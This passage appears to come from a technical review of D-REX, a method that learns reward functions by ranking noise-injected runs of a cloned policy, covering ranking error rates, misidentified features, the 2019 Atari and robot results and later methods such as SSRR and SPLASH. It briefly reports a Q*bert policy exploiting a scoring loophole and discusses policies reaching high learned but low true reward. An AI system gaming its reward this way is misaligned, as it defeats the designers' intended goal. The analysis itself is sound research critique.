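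Compounding probably makes the averages easier to rank, because mistakes increase faster with noise than the simple count predicts. But compounding also makes mistakes cluster. One run may go smoothly for 1,000 steps, while another at the same noise level makes a mistake at step 50 and never recovers. Single runs therefore vary far more than Hoeffding's inequality allows, because it assumes independent steps.

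### Single runs in the wrong order

The main text of the D-REX paper states that the noise levels order the expected returns correctly "with high probability", which is a stronger claim than the appendix supports. An expected return is an average over all possible runs, so it doesn't vary by chance as the return of a single run does. D-REX compares single runs.

Suppose a clone's return averages 800 at one noise level and 600 at a higher one, with a standard deviation of 300 across runs at each level. The difference in return between a run at each level averages 200, with a standard deviation of 300 × √2, or about 424. If the returns follow a normal distribution, the noisier run has the higher return about 32% of the time. If the average at the higher noise level is 200 instead of 600, this happens about 8% of the time.

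| Difference between the average returns | Pairs of runs in the wrong order |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 41% |
| 200 | 32% |
| 400 | 17% |
| 600 | 8% |

A spread of this size is realistic. Without added noise, the clones in the D-REX paper had an average return of 944 on Hopper with a standard deviation of 208, and 1,269 on Beam Rider with a standard deviation of 777.

The robot that tips over gives similar results without a normal distribution. At ε = 0.5 it lasts twice as long on average as at ε = 1, but in about a third of pairs the run at ε = 0.5 ends first because the torque that tips the robot over happens to come early.

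This is why it helps to discard pairs of runs with similar noise levels, as D-REX does for the robots. Suppose the average return falls linearly from 1,000 at ε = 0 to 0 at ε = 1, again with a standard deviation of 300. With the 20 noise levels of the robot experiments, about 24% of all labeled pairs would be in the wrong order. Removing the pairs whose noise levels differ by less than 0.3, about 37% of which would be wrong, would lower the error rate to about 13%.

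The filter compares noise levels, but the reliability of a label depends on the difference in returns. If the robot falls over almost at once at any noise level of 0.5 or above, then runs at 0.5 and 0.9 are equally bad, and the label for that pair is no better than chance even though the levels are far apart.

### How many wrong labels the reward can tolerate

The best evidence on tolerance for ranking errors is the Hopper test in the T-REX paper, where Brown and colleagues found that the method worked well until about 15% of the pairs were in the wrong order. The 13% in the example above would be just within this limit.

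That test was easy in some respects. It used only nine demonstrations, which make 36 pairs, so 15% is about five wrong pairs. Swapping neighbors also mostly misorders demonstrations of similar quality, which does little harm. A noise ranking, by contrast, can place a run that happened to go very well below one that went very badly.

The rankings by Amazon Mechanical Turk workers contained more errors. For Beam Rider, 37% of the workers' labels were wrong, but T-REX still averaged 3,457, compared with 3,336 using the correct ranking. The best demonstration scored 1,332. For Enduro, 41% of the labels were wrong, and T-REX averaged 0.03, compared with 587 using the correct ranking. With the workers' labels, T-REX beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. Brown and colleagues report the best of three training runs for each game, so small differences between these scores mean little.

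Some wrong labels are harmless under the pairwise ranking loss. If a share q of the labels for a certain kind of pair is wrong, the loss is lowest when the network gives the better run a probability of 1 − q. The difference between the two learned returns is then ln((1 − q)/q), which is 1.73 if 15% of the labels are wrong and 0.75 if 32% are. The difference shrinks as the share of wrong labels grows, but it keeps the right sign until half of them are wrong. With only a few dozen pairs, a network can also memorize the wrong labels, which is less of a danger with the thousands of pairs that D-REX generates.

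Producing more runs only helps with labeling errors that come from chance. If some amount of noise improves the clone, as in Breakout when the ball has yet to be launched, most labels in that range of noise are wrong, and more runs make the network assign a higher probability to the wrong order.

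## What a noise ranking reveals about the reward

Even if the noise ranking is correct, and a lower noise level always means a higher average return, the learner must still infer which parts of the behavior earned that return. Brown and colleagues prove that the learned policy will outperform the demonstrations if they are far enough from optimal, the learned reward is accurate enough, and reinforcement learning gets close enough to the best policy. The noise ranking is meant to make the reward accurate.

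### Features that fade and features that grow

Brown and colleagues explain why ranking by noise should work in terms of features, such as forward speed or torso height. If a feature decreases as noise increases, it probably adds to the true reward. If the feature increases with noise, it probably lowers the true reward. A feature that stays the same at every noise level probably has no effect, so the learner can ignore it.

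For example, the running robot might have these totals over 1,000 steps:

| Feature | ε = 0 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | Inferred effect on reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meters covered | 40 | 15 | 2 | Positive |
| Steps spent lying down | 0 | 400 | 900 | Negative |
| Steps in daylight | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | None |
| Steps dragging the left leg | 600 | 250 | 20 | Positive |

The last inference is wrong. The clone drags its leg because the demonstrator did, and random torques rarely reproduce the habit, so the dragging diminishes as noise increases, just as forward progress does. Anything that the demonstrator does consistently and a random policy does not will look as if it adds to the reward.

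Ignoring features that don't change can also be a mistake. If neither the clone nor a random policy ever jumps over a hurdle, the number of jumps is zero at every noise level, so the ranking doesn't show whether jumping is valuable.

Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, showed that a learner can do substantially better than the expert if a person specifies which features help and which hurt. Brown and colleagues point out that this method also needs features designed by hand. D-REX instead estimates from the noise whether each feature helps or hurts, so it can be wrong, as with the dragged leg.

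Such errors can be harmful once reinforcement learning optimizes the reward. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found that when rewards are learned from comparisons, irrelevant features and errors in the comparisons both make misidentification more likely. Optimizing a misidentified reward tends to lead the policy to behavior that is unlike the training data and has a high learned reward but a low true reward. For the robot, one irrelevant feature could be smooth movement, which fades as noise increases, so the robot might earn a high learned reward by standing still.

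### Each pair as a constraint

If the reward is a weighted sum of features, each comparison between noise levels limits which weights are possible. Let w be the list of weights and Φ_ε the expected total of each feature over a run at noise level ε. The expected return is then w · Φ_ε, and a correct ranking requires

$$w \cdot (\Phi_{\varepsilon_1} - \Phi_{\varepsilon_2}) > 0 \quad \text{whenever } \varepsilon_1 < \varepsilon_2$$

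In the table, the robot covers 25 more meters at ε = 0 than at ε = 0.5 and spends 400 fewer steps lying down. If these are the only two features, a reward of 1 per meter and −0.01 per step lying down satisfies the constraint, because 25 + 4 is positive. A reward of 1 per meter and +0.1 per step lying down violates it, because 25 − 40 is negative. The weights that satisfy a constraint all lie on one side of a line through the origin, or of a plane through the origin if there are three features.

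D-REX applies the pairwise ranking loss to single runs, so a reward that violates one of these inequalities gets a higher loss but is not ruled out.

### One-step problems give a single constraint

Suppose the task is over after one action. At noise level ε, the policy acts like the clone with probability 1 − ε and at random with probability ε, so its expected features are a weighted average of the two:

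$$\Phi_\varepsilon = (1-\varepsilon)\,\Phi_{BC} + \varepsilon\,\Phi_{rand}$$

As noise rises, the expected features move along a straight line from the clone's to the random policy's. The difference between any two noise levels is therefore

$$\Phi_{\varepsilon_1} - \Phi_{\varepsilon_2} = (\varepsilon_2 - \varepsilon_1)(\Phi_{BC} - \Phi_{rand})$$

The factor ε₂ − ε₁ is positive, so it doesn't affect which weights satisfy the constraint. All 190 pairs of noise levels in the robot schedule would give the same constraint, that the clone has a higher expected return than a random policy. D-REX assumes this from the start, so the ranking adds no new information.

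### Longer tasks give more

In a longer task, the effects of noise multiply. Suppose a game has four buttons and two steps. Pressing the right button at the first step picks up a key, and pressing the right one at the second step opens a door, but only if the player has the key. The clone always presses the right button. With the noise levels from the Atari experiments, the probabilities are:

| Noise level ε | Picks up the key | Opens the door | Expected return if the key costs 1 and the door earns 1 |
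|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.985 | 0.970 | −0.015 |
| 0.25 | 0.813 | 0.660 | −0.152 |
| 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.391 | −0.234 |
| 0.75 | 0.438 | 0.191 | −0.246 |
| 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.063 | −0.188 |

The reward in the last column ranks ε = 1 above ε = 0.75, so the noise ranking counts against it. Comparing only the lowest and highest levels would not have done so, because −0.015 is greater than −0.188. The opposite reward, where the key earns 1 and the door costs 1, ranks ε = 0.25 above ε = 0.02, so the ranking counts against that one too. If x₁ and x₂ are the probabilities of getting the key at two noise levels, the constraint from that pair is

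$$w_{key} + (x_1 + x_2)\,w_{door} > 0$$

The sum x₁ + x₂ takes nine different values across the ten pairs, and each value gives a different constraint. The values range from 0.69 to 1.80, and any weights that satisfy the constraints at these two extremes also satisfy the rest.

The expected features follow a curve here because opening the door requires two correct actions in a row, which makes its probability the square of the key's. *The Value Function Polytope in Reinforcement Learning* (Dadashi, Taïga and colleagues, 2019) proves that the expected returns of mixtures of two policies lie on a straight line if the policies differ in only one state, but can follow a curve otherwise. The same is true of features, since a feature's expected total is the policy's return when that feature is the reward. Even a long task therefore gives a single constraint if noise changes the clone's behavior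 in only one state.

### Why the theorem on random constraints does not apply

The D-REX paper proves that a few comparisons can greatly reduce the ambiguity in the reward. Each comparison drawn at random halves the set of wrong rewards that remain, so removing x percent of them takes log₂(1/(1 − x/100)) comparisons. Seven comparisons remove 99%, and ten remove 99.9%.

The proof assumes that comparisons are drawn at random from all possible pairs of trajectories and ranked by the true reward. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can do this in practice, and offer noise injection as a way to get a wide variety of comparisons. But every noisy run comes from a policy between the clone and random behavior, so the comparisons constrain the reward in similar ways. In the key-and-door game, the first pair rules out half of the possible directions for the reward's weight vector. All ten pairs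 rule out about 57%, whereas the formula gives 99.9% for ten random comparisons.

The formula is optimistic even for random comparisons, because its proof assumes that each wrong reward conflicts with about the same number of comparisons. A nearly correct reward conflicts with very few, so a random comparison rarely rules it out, and progress slows as the set of remaining candidates shrinks. Even with unlimited data, several reward functions often fit equally well. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) analyzes this ambiguity for several kinds of data, including comparisons of trajectories.

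### When the best action is one the clone never takes

Suppose a one-step task has three actions, with true rewards of 6, 9 and 0. The demonstrator and the clone always take the first action. The random policy averages 5, so the expected return falls steadily from 6 to 5 as noise rises, and the noise ranking is correct.

D-REX then compares single runs, for instance at ε = 0.2 and ε = 0.8. The probability of action 1 is 0.87 at the lower noise level and 0.47 at the higher. Among pairs where one run takes action 1 and the other takes action 2, the run with action 1 is less noisy 88% of the time. The ranking loss is therefore lowest when the learned reward of action 1 is about 2 higher than that of action 2. The same gap applies to action 3, because actions 2 and 3 are equally likely at every noise level. The learned reward therefore puts action 1 first and ties the other two, though one is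 worth 9 and the other 0. Reinforcement learning on this reward returns the clone's policy, and more runs or noise levels would not change that.

The same tie appears in the D-REX paper's three-action problem, where the actions are running, standing still and crashing. A person ranking all three outcomes puts standing still above crashing, but a noise ranking of the expert's clone does not, because random actions produce both equally often.

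To do better than the demonstrator, the learner needs features that let it estimate the reward of actions the clone never takes. Suppose the three actions are running at 2, 3 and 0 meters per second, and the learned reward is a single weight times speed. The clone averages 2 meters per second and the random policy 1.67, so ranking the clone higher requires a positive weight. The learned reward is then highest for running at 3 meters per second, which the clone never does.

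A more flexible network could also fit this ranking with a reward that peaks at 2 meters per second, since random actions produce a speed of 3 meters per second as often as they produce no movement. This is less of a problem for the simulated robots, because random torques almost never make a robot run faster than the clone. The noisy runs therefore contain few fast, low-ranked examples that would keep a network that has learned to reward speed from also rewarding speeds above the demonstrator's.

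### A counterexample from 2026

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the ranking loss learns a reward that favors a worthless action, although every comparison is correct. The task again has one step and three actions, but action 1 is worth 1 and the others are worth 0. Two of the four demonstrators behave identically and rarely take action 1, for example 1% of the time.

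| Demonstrator | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | True expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1 |
| Middle (two of them) | 1% | 99% | 0% | 0.01 |
| Worst | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 |

The learner gets three comparisons, which rank the best demonstrator and each of the middle ones above the worst. None ranks the best above the middle ones. The learned rewards cannot be negative and must add up to 1, so giving more to action 2 leaves less for action 1. Two of the three comparisons depend mostly on action 2, so the loss is lowest when action 2 gets the whole reward. The total loss is then 1.33, compared with 1.69 for the true reward.

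Kim and colleagues conclude that the counterexample also applies to D-REX because it uses the same loss once it has generated its ranking, but D-REX could not produce these demonstrators by adding noise to a clone. Any noise level ε above zero gives each of the three actions a probability of at least ε/3, while each demonstrator has at least one action it never takes. Each demonstrator could therefore only be a clone without noise, and D-REX has only one such clone.

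The counterexample also leaves out comparisons, whereas D-REX ranks every pair of noise levels except those it discards as too close. Adding the two comparisons between the best demonstrator and the middle ones makes the loss lowest when action 1 gets the whole reward. A few noisy runs could look like the counterexample by chance, but they are just as likely to have actions 2 and 3 swapped, so the effect averages out over many runs. The counterexample therefore shows that the ranking loss can fail on correct but poorly chosen comparisons, which D-REX does not use.

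### Bounds on how bad each demonstrator is

In place of a ranking, Kim and colleagues use an upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible return. If demonstrator k has policy π_k and limit b_k, a reward r is acceptable only if

$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi \mid r) - J(\pi_k \mid r) \le b_k$$

The rewards that satisfy this for every demonstrator make up the *feasible reward set*, which can only shrink as demonstrators are added. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) had already shown that imperfect demonstrators can greatly reduce the ambiguity when an optimal one is also available. Kim and colleagues prove that the set can come close to the correct rewards without an optimal demonstrator, if the demonstrators together cover enough of the task and their limits are accurate.

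In the counterexample, the best demonstrator has a limit of 0, so action 1 must have the highest reward. But setting this limit amounts to telling the learner that the best demonstrator is optimal, which the learner can't infer from the three comparisons.

The feasible set usually still contains many rewards, including a constant one. To choose among them, Kim and colleagues take the reward that most favors the average demonstrator over a much worse policy, and suggest using a uniformly random policy if there is no obvious choice for the worse one. With a random policy, this method is close to D-REX with a single noise level of 1 and has the same weakness. In the example with rewards of 6, 9 and 0, a demonstrator who takes only action 1 would again lead to a reward that favors action 1.

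The method does better when several demonstrators are good at different things. Kim and colleagues tested this in a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. They measured how far the best policy under the true reward fell short of optimal under the learned reward. This shortfall dropped from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with twenty. For maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for the reward that makes the recorded behavior most probable, it barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550. They say the ranking-based method did worse than both, but they gave no figures for it.

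Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the limits may be unknown in practice, and suggest starting with loose limits and gradually tightening them. They also allow comparisons as extra constraints, each requiring one demonstrator to beat another by a minimum margin. A noise ranking could supply the order but not the margins, and if the margins were zero, a constant reward would still satisfy the constraints.

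## What D-REX achieved in its experiments

In 2019, Brown and colleagues tested D-REX on the simulated robots Hopper and HalfCheetah and on seven Atari games. The learned policy scored higher than the best demonstration in eight of the nine tasks. How much the noise ranking contributed is less clear, because in several tasks a reward just for staying alive would also have raised the score.

### How the 2019 tests worked

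The demonstrations came from partially trained policies rather than people. Brown and colleagues trained a policy on the true reward with PPO, saving a copy every 10,240 simulation steps for the robots and every 51,200 for the games. They then chose a copy that did much better than random play but much worse than the fully trained policy, and used its runs as the demonstrations.

A half-trained policy may be easier to improve on than a person because the true reward has already shaped its behavior, and more training would remove most of its faults. A person's faults, such as a habit of dragging one leg, may be unrelated to the true reward.

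After learning a reward from the noisy runs, the researchers used PPO again to train a new policy, for 1 million steps on the robots and 50 million frames on the games. They trained three policies per task from different random seeds, ran each 20 times, and reported the best of the three averages. Choosing the best policy requires the true reward, which a real user wouldn't have, and it raises the reported scores. For example, if policies from different seeds average 1,000 with a standard deviation of 300, the best of three will score about 1,254 on average. The other learning methods appear to have been scored the same way, so this mainly favors D-REX over the demonstrator.

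The two comparison methods are the clone without added noise and generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). GAIL trains a policy together with a classifier that learns to tell the policy's behavior from the demonstrator's. The policy earns more reward when its behavior looks more like the demonstrator's. The table gives average true returns, with standard deviations in parentheses.

| Task | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | D-REX | Clone | GAIL |
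|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,029 | 1,168 | 2,072 (1,574) | 944 (208) | 2,700 (692) |
| HalfCheetah | 188 | 188 | 973 (96) | −116 (180) | 85 (86) |
| Beam Rider | 1,524 | 2,216 | 7,220 (2,222) | 1,269 (777) | 1,778 (787) |
| Breakout | 34.5 | 59 | 94.7 (16.5) | 29.8 (10.1) | 0.3 (0.4) |
| Enduro | 85.5 | 134 | 247.9 (88.4) | 83.4 (27.0) | 62.4 (24.0) |
| Pong | 3.7 | 14 | −9.5 (9.8) | 8.6 (9.5) | −3.4 (3.8) |
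| Q\*bert | 770 | 850 | 22,544 (7,434) | 1,014 (721) | 738 (311) |
| Seaquest | 524 | 720 | 801 (4.4) | 530 (110) | 554 (109) |
| Space Invaders | 539 | 930 | 1,123 (501) | 427 (187) | 365 (140) |

D-REX can work even when the cloned policy is poor. On HalfCheetah, the clone scored 304 points below the demonstrator, but D-REX still used it to learn a reward function, and a policy trained on that reward scored 973.

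### The average gain on the Atari games

Brown and colleagues report that D-REX beat the best demonstration by 77% on Hopper, 418% on HalfCheetah and an average of 39% on the Atari games. The Atari average leaves out Q\*bert, where the learned policy exploited a known loophole that allows nearly unlimited points. The policy scored 27 times as much as the best demonstration on that game, and including it would have raised the average to about 400%.

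The 39% does include Pong, the one task where D-REX did worse than the demonstrations. The individual gains are:

| Game | Change from the best demonstration |
|---|---|
| Beam Rider | +226% |
| Enduro | +85% |
| Breakout | +61% |
| Space Invaders | +21% |
| Seaquest | +11% |
| Pong | −168% |

The gains for single games are more informative than the average, which would be 81% without Pong. A percentage makes little sense for Pong, because its score is points won minus points lost and runs from −21 to 21. If the scale started at 0, the best demonstration would have 35 points and D-REX 11.5, so the change would be −67% and the six-game average 56%. Beam Rider adds more to the average than the other four gains combined.

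### Hopper and Pong

GAIL scored higher than D-REX on Hopper, with 2,700 against 2,072. D-REX's runs also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1,574. For example, its average and standard deviation would be about the same if the robot hopped well in half the runs, scoring 3,650, and failed early in the other half, scoring 500.

It's surprising that GAIL scored more than twice as high as the best of the demonstrations, since it is designed to imitate them. One possible reason is that common versions of GAIL give a positive reward at every step. Hopper's episodes normally end when the robot falls, so this reward teaches the policy to keep the robot upright, and the benchmark's own reward includes a bonus for each step it stays up.

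In Pong, the clone won by an average of 8.6 points and D-REX lost by an average of 9.5, so the policy trained on the learned reward was worse than the clone. In its worst run, D-REX lost 21–0. Brown and colleagues do not explain the failure, but the squashed reward, which is positive at every step, may have contributed. A game of Pong ends when one side has 21 points, so a policy that wins quickly collects reward for fewer steps than one that plays a long, close game.

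### A constant reward for staying alive

Brown and colleagues trained policies on a constant reward of 1 per step, with all other settings the same as for D-REX. These policies show how much survival alone can achieve. The last column below gives the share of D-REX's gain over the average demonstration that the constant reward also achieved.

| Game | Constant reward | D-REX | Share of D-REX's gain |
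|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 5,584 | 7,220 | 71% |
| Breakout | 68.9 | 94.7 | 57% |
| Enduro | 0 | 247.9 | None |
| Pong | −5.3 | −9.5 | D-REX made no gain |
| Q\*bert | 17,074 | 22,544 | 75% |
| Seaquest | 1 | 801 | None |
| Space Invaders | 624 | 1,123 | 15% |

A policy trained on the constant reward, which uses no demonstrations, beat the best demonstration in Beam Rider, Breakout and Q\*bert. In these games, most of D-REX's gain over the average demonstration could have come from survival. The Q\*bert score is especially weak evidence that the learned reward captured the demonstrator's goal, since a policy trained only to stay alive also scored 20 times the best demonstration.

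In Enduro and Seaquest, a player who does nothing can keep the game going indefinitely, so a policy can maximize the constant reward without playing. D-REX learned to play both games, but this may be partly because a person placed do-nothing trajectories at the bottom of the ranking. Brown and colleagues did not report results for a constant reward with a penalty for idling, which would have been a closer comparison.

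To see what the reward networks responded to in each game, they also covered one small patch of the screen at a time and measured how much the predicted reward changed. In Seaquest, the lowest prediction came one frame before a shark hit the submarine, and covering nearby enemies changed the prediction most. In Breakout, the highest prediction came when many bricks were gone. This is evidence that the networks learned more than to reward survival, since a constant reward for staying alive would be the same in all of these frames.

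The other games are less clear. In Enduro, the network's prediction was highest as the car moved between sections of the track. The lighting changes at that point, so the network may have responded partly to that. In Pong, it responded to the ball and the paddles, but also to some marks outside the playing field. In Q\*bert, it focused on the stairs, which Brown and colleagues found hard to interpret.

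### Episodes that end when the robot falls

The constant-reward test covered only the Atari games. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020) pointed out a similar problem with Hopper in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, which introduced SSRR, a method that builds on D-REX. By default, a Hopper episode ends once the robot reaches an "unhealthy" state, such as falling over. This makes the true return almost proportional to the episode's length, so any constant positive reward, summed over the episode, correlates almost perfectly with the true return.

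Suppose three runs last 100, 400 and 1,000 steps and the robot earns about 2.5 per step. The true returns are then about 250, 1,000 and 2,500. A constant reward of 1 per step gives returns of 100, 400 and 1,000, which have a correlation of about 1 with the true returns, although this reward contains no information about hopping.

This matters because Brown and colleagues also judged the learned rewards by comparing predicted and true returns. They included runs from PPO policies trained for longer than the demonstrator to test whether the predictions remained accurate for better performance. They reported a relatively strong correlation in most tasks. For a robot whose episodes end when it falls, run length alone could produce a strong correlation.

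The objection applies less to how D-REX trains its reward. Chen and colleagues describe the two snippets in each training pair as equally long, so a constant reward would give both the same total. The network can therefore lower its loss only by responding to the states. For the robots, Brown and colleagues also subtracted the running average from the reward before reinforcement learning, so the policy did not automatically receive a positive reward for every step.

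To remove the shortcut, Chen and colleagues switched off early termination for Hopper and for Ant, a four-legged robot. When they reran D-REX, its Hopper policy still scored 39% above the average demonstration.

HalfCheetah is the clearer success of the two robots. Its episodes don't end when the robot falls, so longer survival can't explain its rise from 188 to 973. But its demonstration was very poor. The half-trained policy that Chen and colleagues used as their HalfCheetah demonstrator scored 1,085, more than D-REX reached in 2019. This comparison is rough because the two studies may have used different versions of the robot.

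### The worst runs

An average can hide rare but serious failures, so Brown and colleagues also reported the lowest score in each Atari game.

| Game | D-REX | Demonstrator | GAIL | Clone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 2,916 | 900 | 352 | 528 |
| Breakout | 62 | 17 | 0 | 13 |
| Enduro | 152 | 37 | 13 | 35 |
| Pong | −21 | −5 | −14 | −2 |
| Q\*bert | 7,675 | 575 | 350 | 650 |
| Seaquest | 800 | 320 | 260 | 280 |
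| Space Invaders | 575 | 190 | 235 | 120 |

D-REX had the highest minimum score in every game except Pong. In the five games other than Pong and Space Invaders, even its worst run beat the best demonstration. But these runs come from the best of three trained policies, and the table omits the other two, which sometimes did badly.

The policy's Seaquest scores hardly varied. Their average of 801, minimum of 800 and standard deviation of 4.4 fit 19 runs of exactly 800 points and one of 820. The policy was more consistent than the demonstrator, but the scores suggest that something stopped it at the same point in nearly every game. The submarine may have run out of air, since the reward network's input did not show the oxygen meter.

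Brown and colleagues conclude that the policies are safer than the demonstrator in six of the seven games. That is a strong conclusion to draw from 20 runs per game. A policy that fails badly in 1% of runs has only an 18% chance of doing so at least once in 20 runs.

### Demonstrations as an adjustable style

In *Demonstration-Enhanced Adaptive Multi-Objective Robot Navigation*, de Heuvel, Sethuraman and Bennewitz (2024) later used D-REX to reproduce a style of movement, not to outperform the demonstrator. A mobile robot passing a person can keep its distance, take the shortest route to its goal or follow some other pattern, and the person's preference may change. The researchers trained a single policy that a user can adjust between these styles without retraining it.

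The robot's reward has a fixed part, which rewards progress toward the goal and subtracts 1,000 for a collision. Three adjustable parts each impose a penalty of up to 10 per step. One applies when the robot is within 2 meters of the person, one penalizes time, and the third increases as the robot's behavior becomes less like the demonstrations. The user chooses three weights that add up to 1, and the policy receives them as input along with the sensor readings. With all the weight on time, the robot takes a short route to the goal, while with all of it on the demonstrations, it should move as the demonstrator did.

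de Heuvel and colleagues used D-REX to learn a separate reward from their demonstrations, which could not be ranked because all of them were equally good. In the scripted demonstration, the robot drives straight at the person, turns left at a distance of 1 meter, circles the person clockwise and then heads for the goal. They repeated it with 1,000 random arrangements of obstacles, trained a clone on the recordings and ran it at noise levels from 0 to 0.2. The clone navigated worse as the noise increased. They then used the resulting ranking to train a reward network that took both the state and the robot's action as input.

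In this study, the user wants the robot to copy the detour it makes in circling the person, so D-REX's tendency to reward whatever the demonstrator does consistently is an advantage. A program trying to infer the robot's purpose should ignore that detour, just as it should ignore a runner's dragging leg.

de Heuvel and colleagues ran the policy 100 times in simulation with each of 33 sets of weights. It reached the goal in all 3,300 runs without a collision. To measure how closely it followed the demonstration, they used the *Fréchet distance*. If one person walks along each of two paths, and neither ever turns back, it is the shortest leash that could connect them the whole way. With all the weight on the demonstrations, the average distance was 0.41 meters, although the robot rounded off the sharp corners near the person.

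Removing the action from the reward network's input raised the distance to 0.46 meters, and removing the person's position from the inputs of all the networks raised it to 0.57. With both removed, the robot reached its goal in 79.6% of runs. A simpler reinforcement learning algorithm with the same reward reached the goal in at most 54.5% of runs, but that comparison tests the learning algorithm, not D-REX. de Heuvel and colleagues did not try another way of turning the demonstrations into a reward, so their results show that a noise ranking can teach a style, but not that it does so better than the alternatives.

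The policy had trained only with a person who stood still. When the person walked toward the robot at 0.5 meters per second, the robot still avoided collisions, but it shortened the circle or didn't complete it. The policy also controlled two real robots without a collision: a Turtlebot 2, which it had trained on in simulation, and a Toyota Human Support Robot, which it had never controlled. The Turtlebot followed the demonstrated path more closely than the Toyota robot did.

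### Boats playing capture the flag

The 2019 tasks are mostly short or repetitive. In *SPLASH!*, Crowley, Serlin and colleagues (2025) wanted a reward for a longer, competitive task in which two teams of two boats try to seize each other's flags. They argue that D-REX's rule for snippets, which never pairs an earlier snippet from the less noisy run with a later one from the noisier run, fails in such games. If the team loses both runs, the network may have to rank a late moment from one defeat, when the team is already behind, above the start of the other, when the teams are even. The earliest states therefore tend to get the lowest rewards, even though a losing team is worse off than at the start.

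Crowley and colleagues' method, SPLASH, keeps the noise ranking but changes how the network learns from it. It compares whole runs, sampled at one state in every 40 steps, and discards any pair in which the less noisy run had a lower score or a worse outcome. It also trains the network to give the end of a win a higher reward than the start of a game, and the end of a loss a lower one. Discarding pairs by score requires knowing the score of every run, which D-REX doesn't need. Crowley and colleagues reply that a score is often easy to define for a finished run.

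The cloning step was also different. A person played 50 recorded games, steering the boats by choosing among seven options such as "attack", "guard" and "retreat", and won 47. A clone that learned to choose options won 99 of 100 games against a hand-written opponent, while a clone that learned the steering commands from the same games won only 2. This matters for any noise ranking, because noise can hardly worsen a clone that already loses nearly every game.

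Crowley and colleagues ran the options clone 100 times at each of four noise levels from 0.5 to 1, where noise replaces the clone's choice with a random option. They left out lower noise levels and discarded runs that scored above 2 to test whether the learned reward also recognized play better than the training runs. D-REX received the same clone, noise levels and number of training pairs. In their plots, SPLASH's predicted returns stay much closer to the true score than D-REX's do. Over a single game, the SPLASH reward rises when the team captures a flag and falls when the opponent does, while the D-REX reward fluctuates without clearly following either.

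Crowley and colleagues did not train a policy on either reward, so the comparison doesn't show which one would produce better play. They did play three games with real boats on the Charles River in Boston, with one win, one loss and one tie. They see this as evidence that SPLASH learns accurate rewards, but the boats ran the clone, which learned only from the demonstrations. The games therefore show that the clone works outside the simulator, but they don't test the reward.

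Crowley and colleagues also note that T-REX had trouble with long Atari games such as Hero. The appendix to the D-REX paper describes which parts of Hero's screen to mask but gives no score for the game, so no published result shows whether the noise ranking helped on Hero.

### Choosing between reward functions

A noise ranking can also help to choose between rewards that already exist. *PROF* (2025) describes a method in which a language model writes several candidate reward functions as code, and expert demonstrations decide between them. Each candidate gets a *dominance score*, which compares the returns it assigns to three kinds of trajectories. If λ is a threshold that the method computes from the experts' returns, then

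$$S = \frac{1}{2}\left(\text{share of unlabeled trajectories with return} \le \lambda \;+\; \text{share of noisy trajectories with return} < \lambda\right)$$

Suppose a candidate reward puts 80% of the unlabeled trajectories and 95% of the noisy ones below the threshold. Its score is (0.80 + 0.95) / 2 = 0.875, and it is selected if no other candidate scores higher. Like D-REX, the method assumes that adding noise to a trajectory makes it worse. But here the noisy trajectories only help to select a reward, so a few wrong comparisons matter only if they change which candidate scores highest.

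The method adds no noise to the last step of any trajectory. In many tasks, that step determines whether the run succeeded, and noise there could turn a failure into a success.

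## Fitting the noise–performance curve

A noise ranking places a run with 10% random actions above one with 50%, but doesn't specify by how much. Chen and colleagues regard this as a basic flaw in D-REX. Their method, self-supervised reward regression (SSRR), estimates how quickly performance falls as noise rises and trains the reward network to reproduce that curve.

### The middle of three noise levels

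Take three runs at noise levels ε₁ < ε₂ < ε₃, with learned returns r₁, r₂ and r₃. They form three pairs, and the pairwise ranking loss adds up to

$$L = \log(1+e^{r_2-r_1}) + \log(1+e^{r_3-r_2}) + \log(1+e^{r_3-r_1})$$

Chen and colleagues prove that minimizing this loss puts r₂ exactly halfway between r₁ and r₃. The proof has to hold r₁ and r₃ fixed, because the loss keeps falling as the gaps widen and would otherwise have no minimum. Only the first two terms contain r₂, so the derivative is

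$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r_2} = \frac{1}{1+e^{r_1-r_2}} - \frac{1}{1+e^{r_2-r_3}}$$

The first fraction is the probability the network assigns to the wrong order of runs 1 and 2, and the second is the same probability for runs 2 and 3. They are equal when r₁ − r₂ = r₂ − r₃, or r₂ = (r₁ + r₃)/2. The derivative is negative below this point and positive above it, so this is the minimum.

The noise levels do not appear in the result. As an extreme case, Chen and colleagues compare levels 0, 0.5 and 1 with levels 0, 0.01 and 1. The loss pulls the middle return to the same halfway point in both cases, although a robot that takes one random action in a hundred should perform much better than one that takes fifty in a hundred.

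With four levels the returns are no longer evenly spaced, but they still depend only on rank. Suppose the top return is 3 and the bottom one is 0. Setting the derivative for r₂ to zero gives

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{r_1-r_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{r_2-r_3}} + \frac{1}{1+e^{r_2-r_4}}$$

The condition for r₃ mirrors the one for r₂. The solution is r₂ = 2.18 and r₃ = 0.82, so the gaps between successive runs are 0.82, 1.36 and 0.82. Run 2 has one run above pushing it down and two below pushing it up, so it ends up higher than the evenly spaced value of 2. The results would be the same for noise levels of 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1 as for 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 1.

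### Why the network can't choose each return freely

The proof assumes that training can set each of the three returns to any value, independently of the others. But in D-REX, all three come from a single network that scores states, so two runs that pass through nearly the same states must have nearly the same return.

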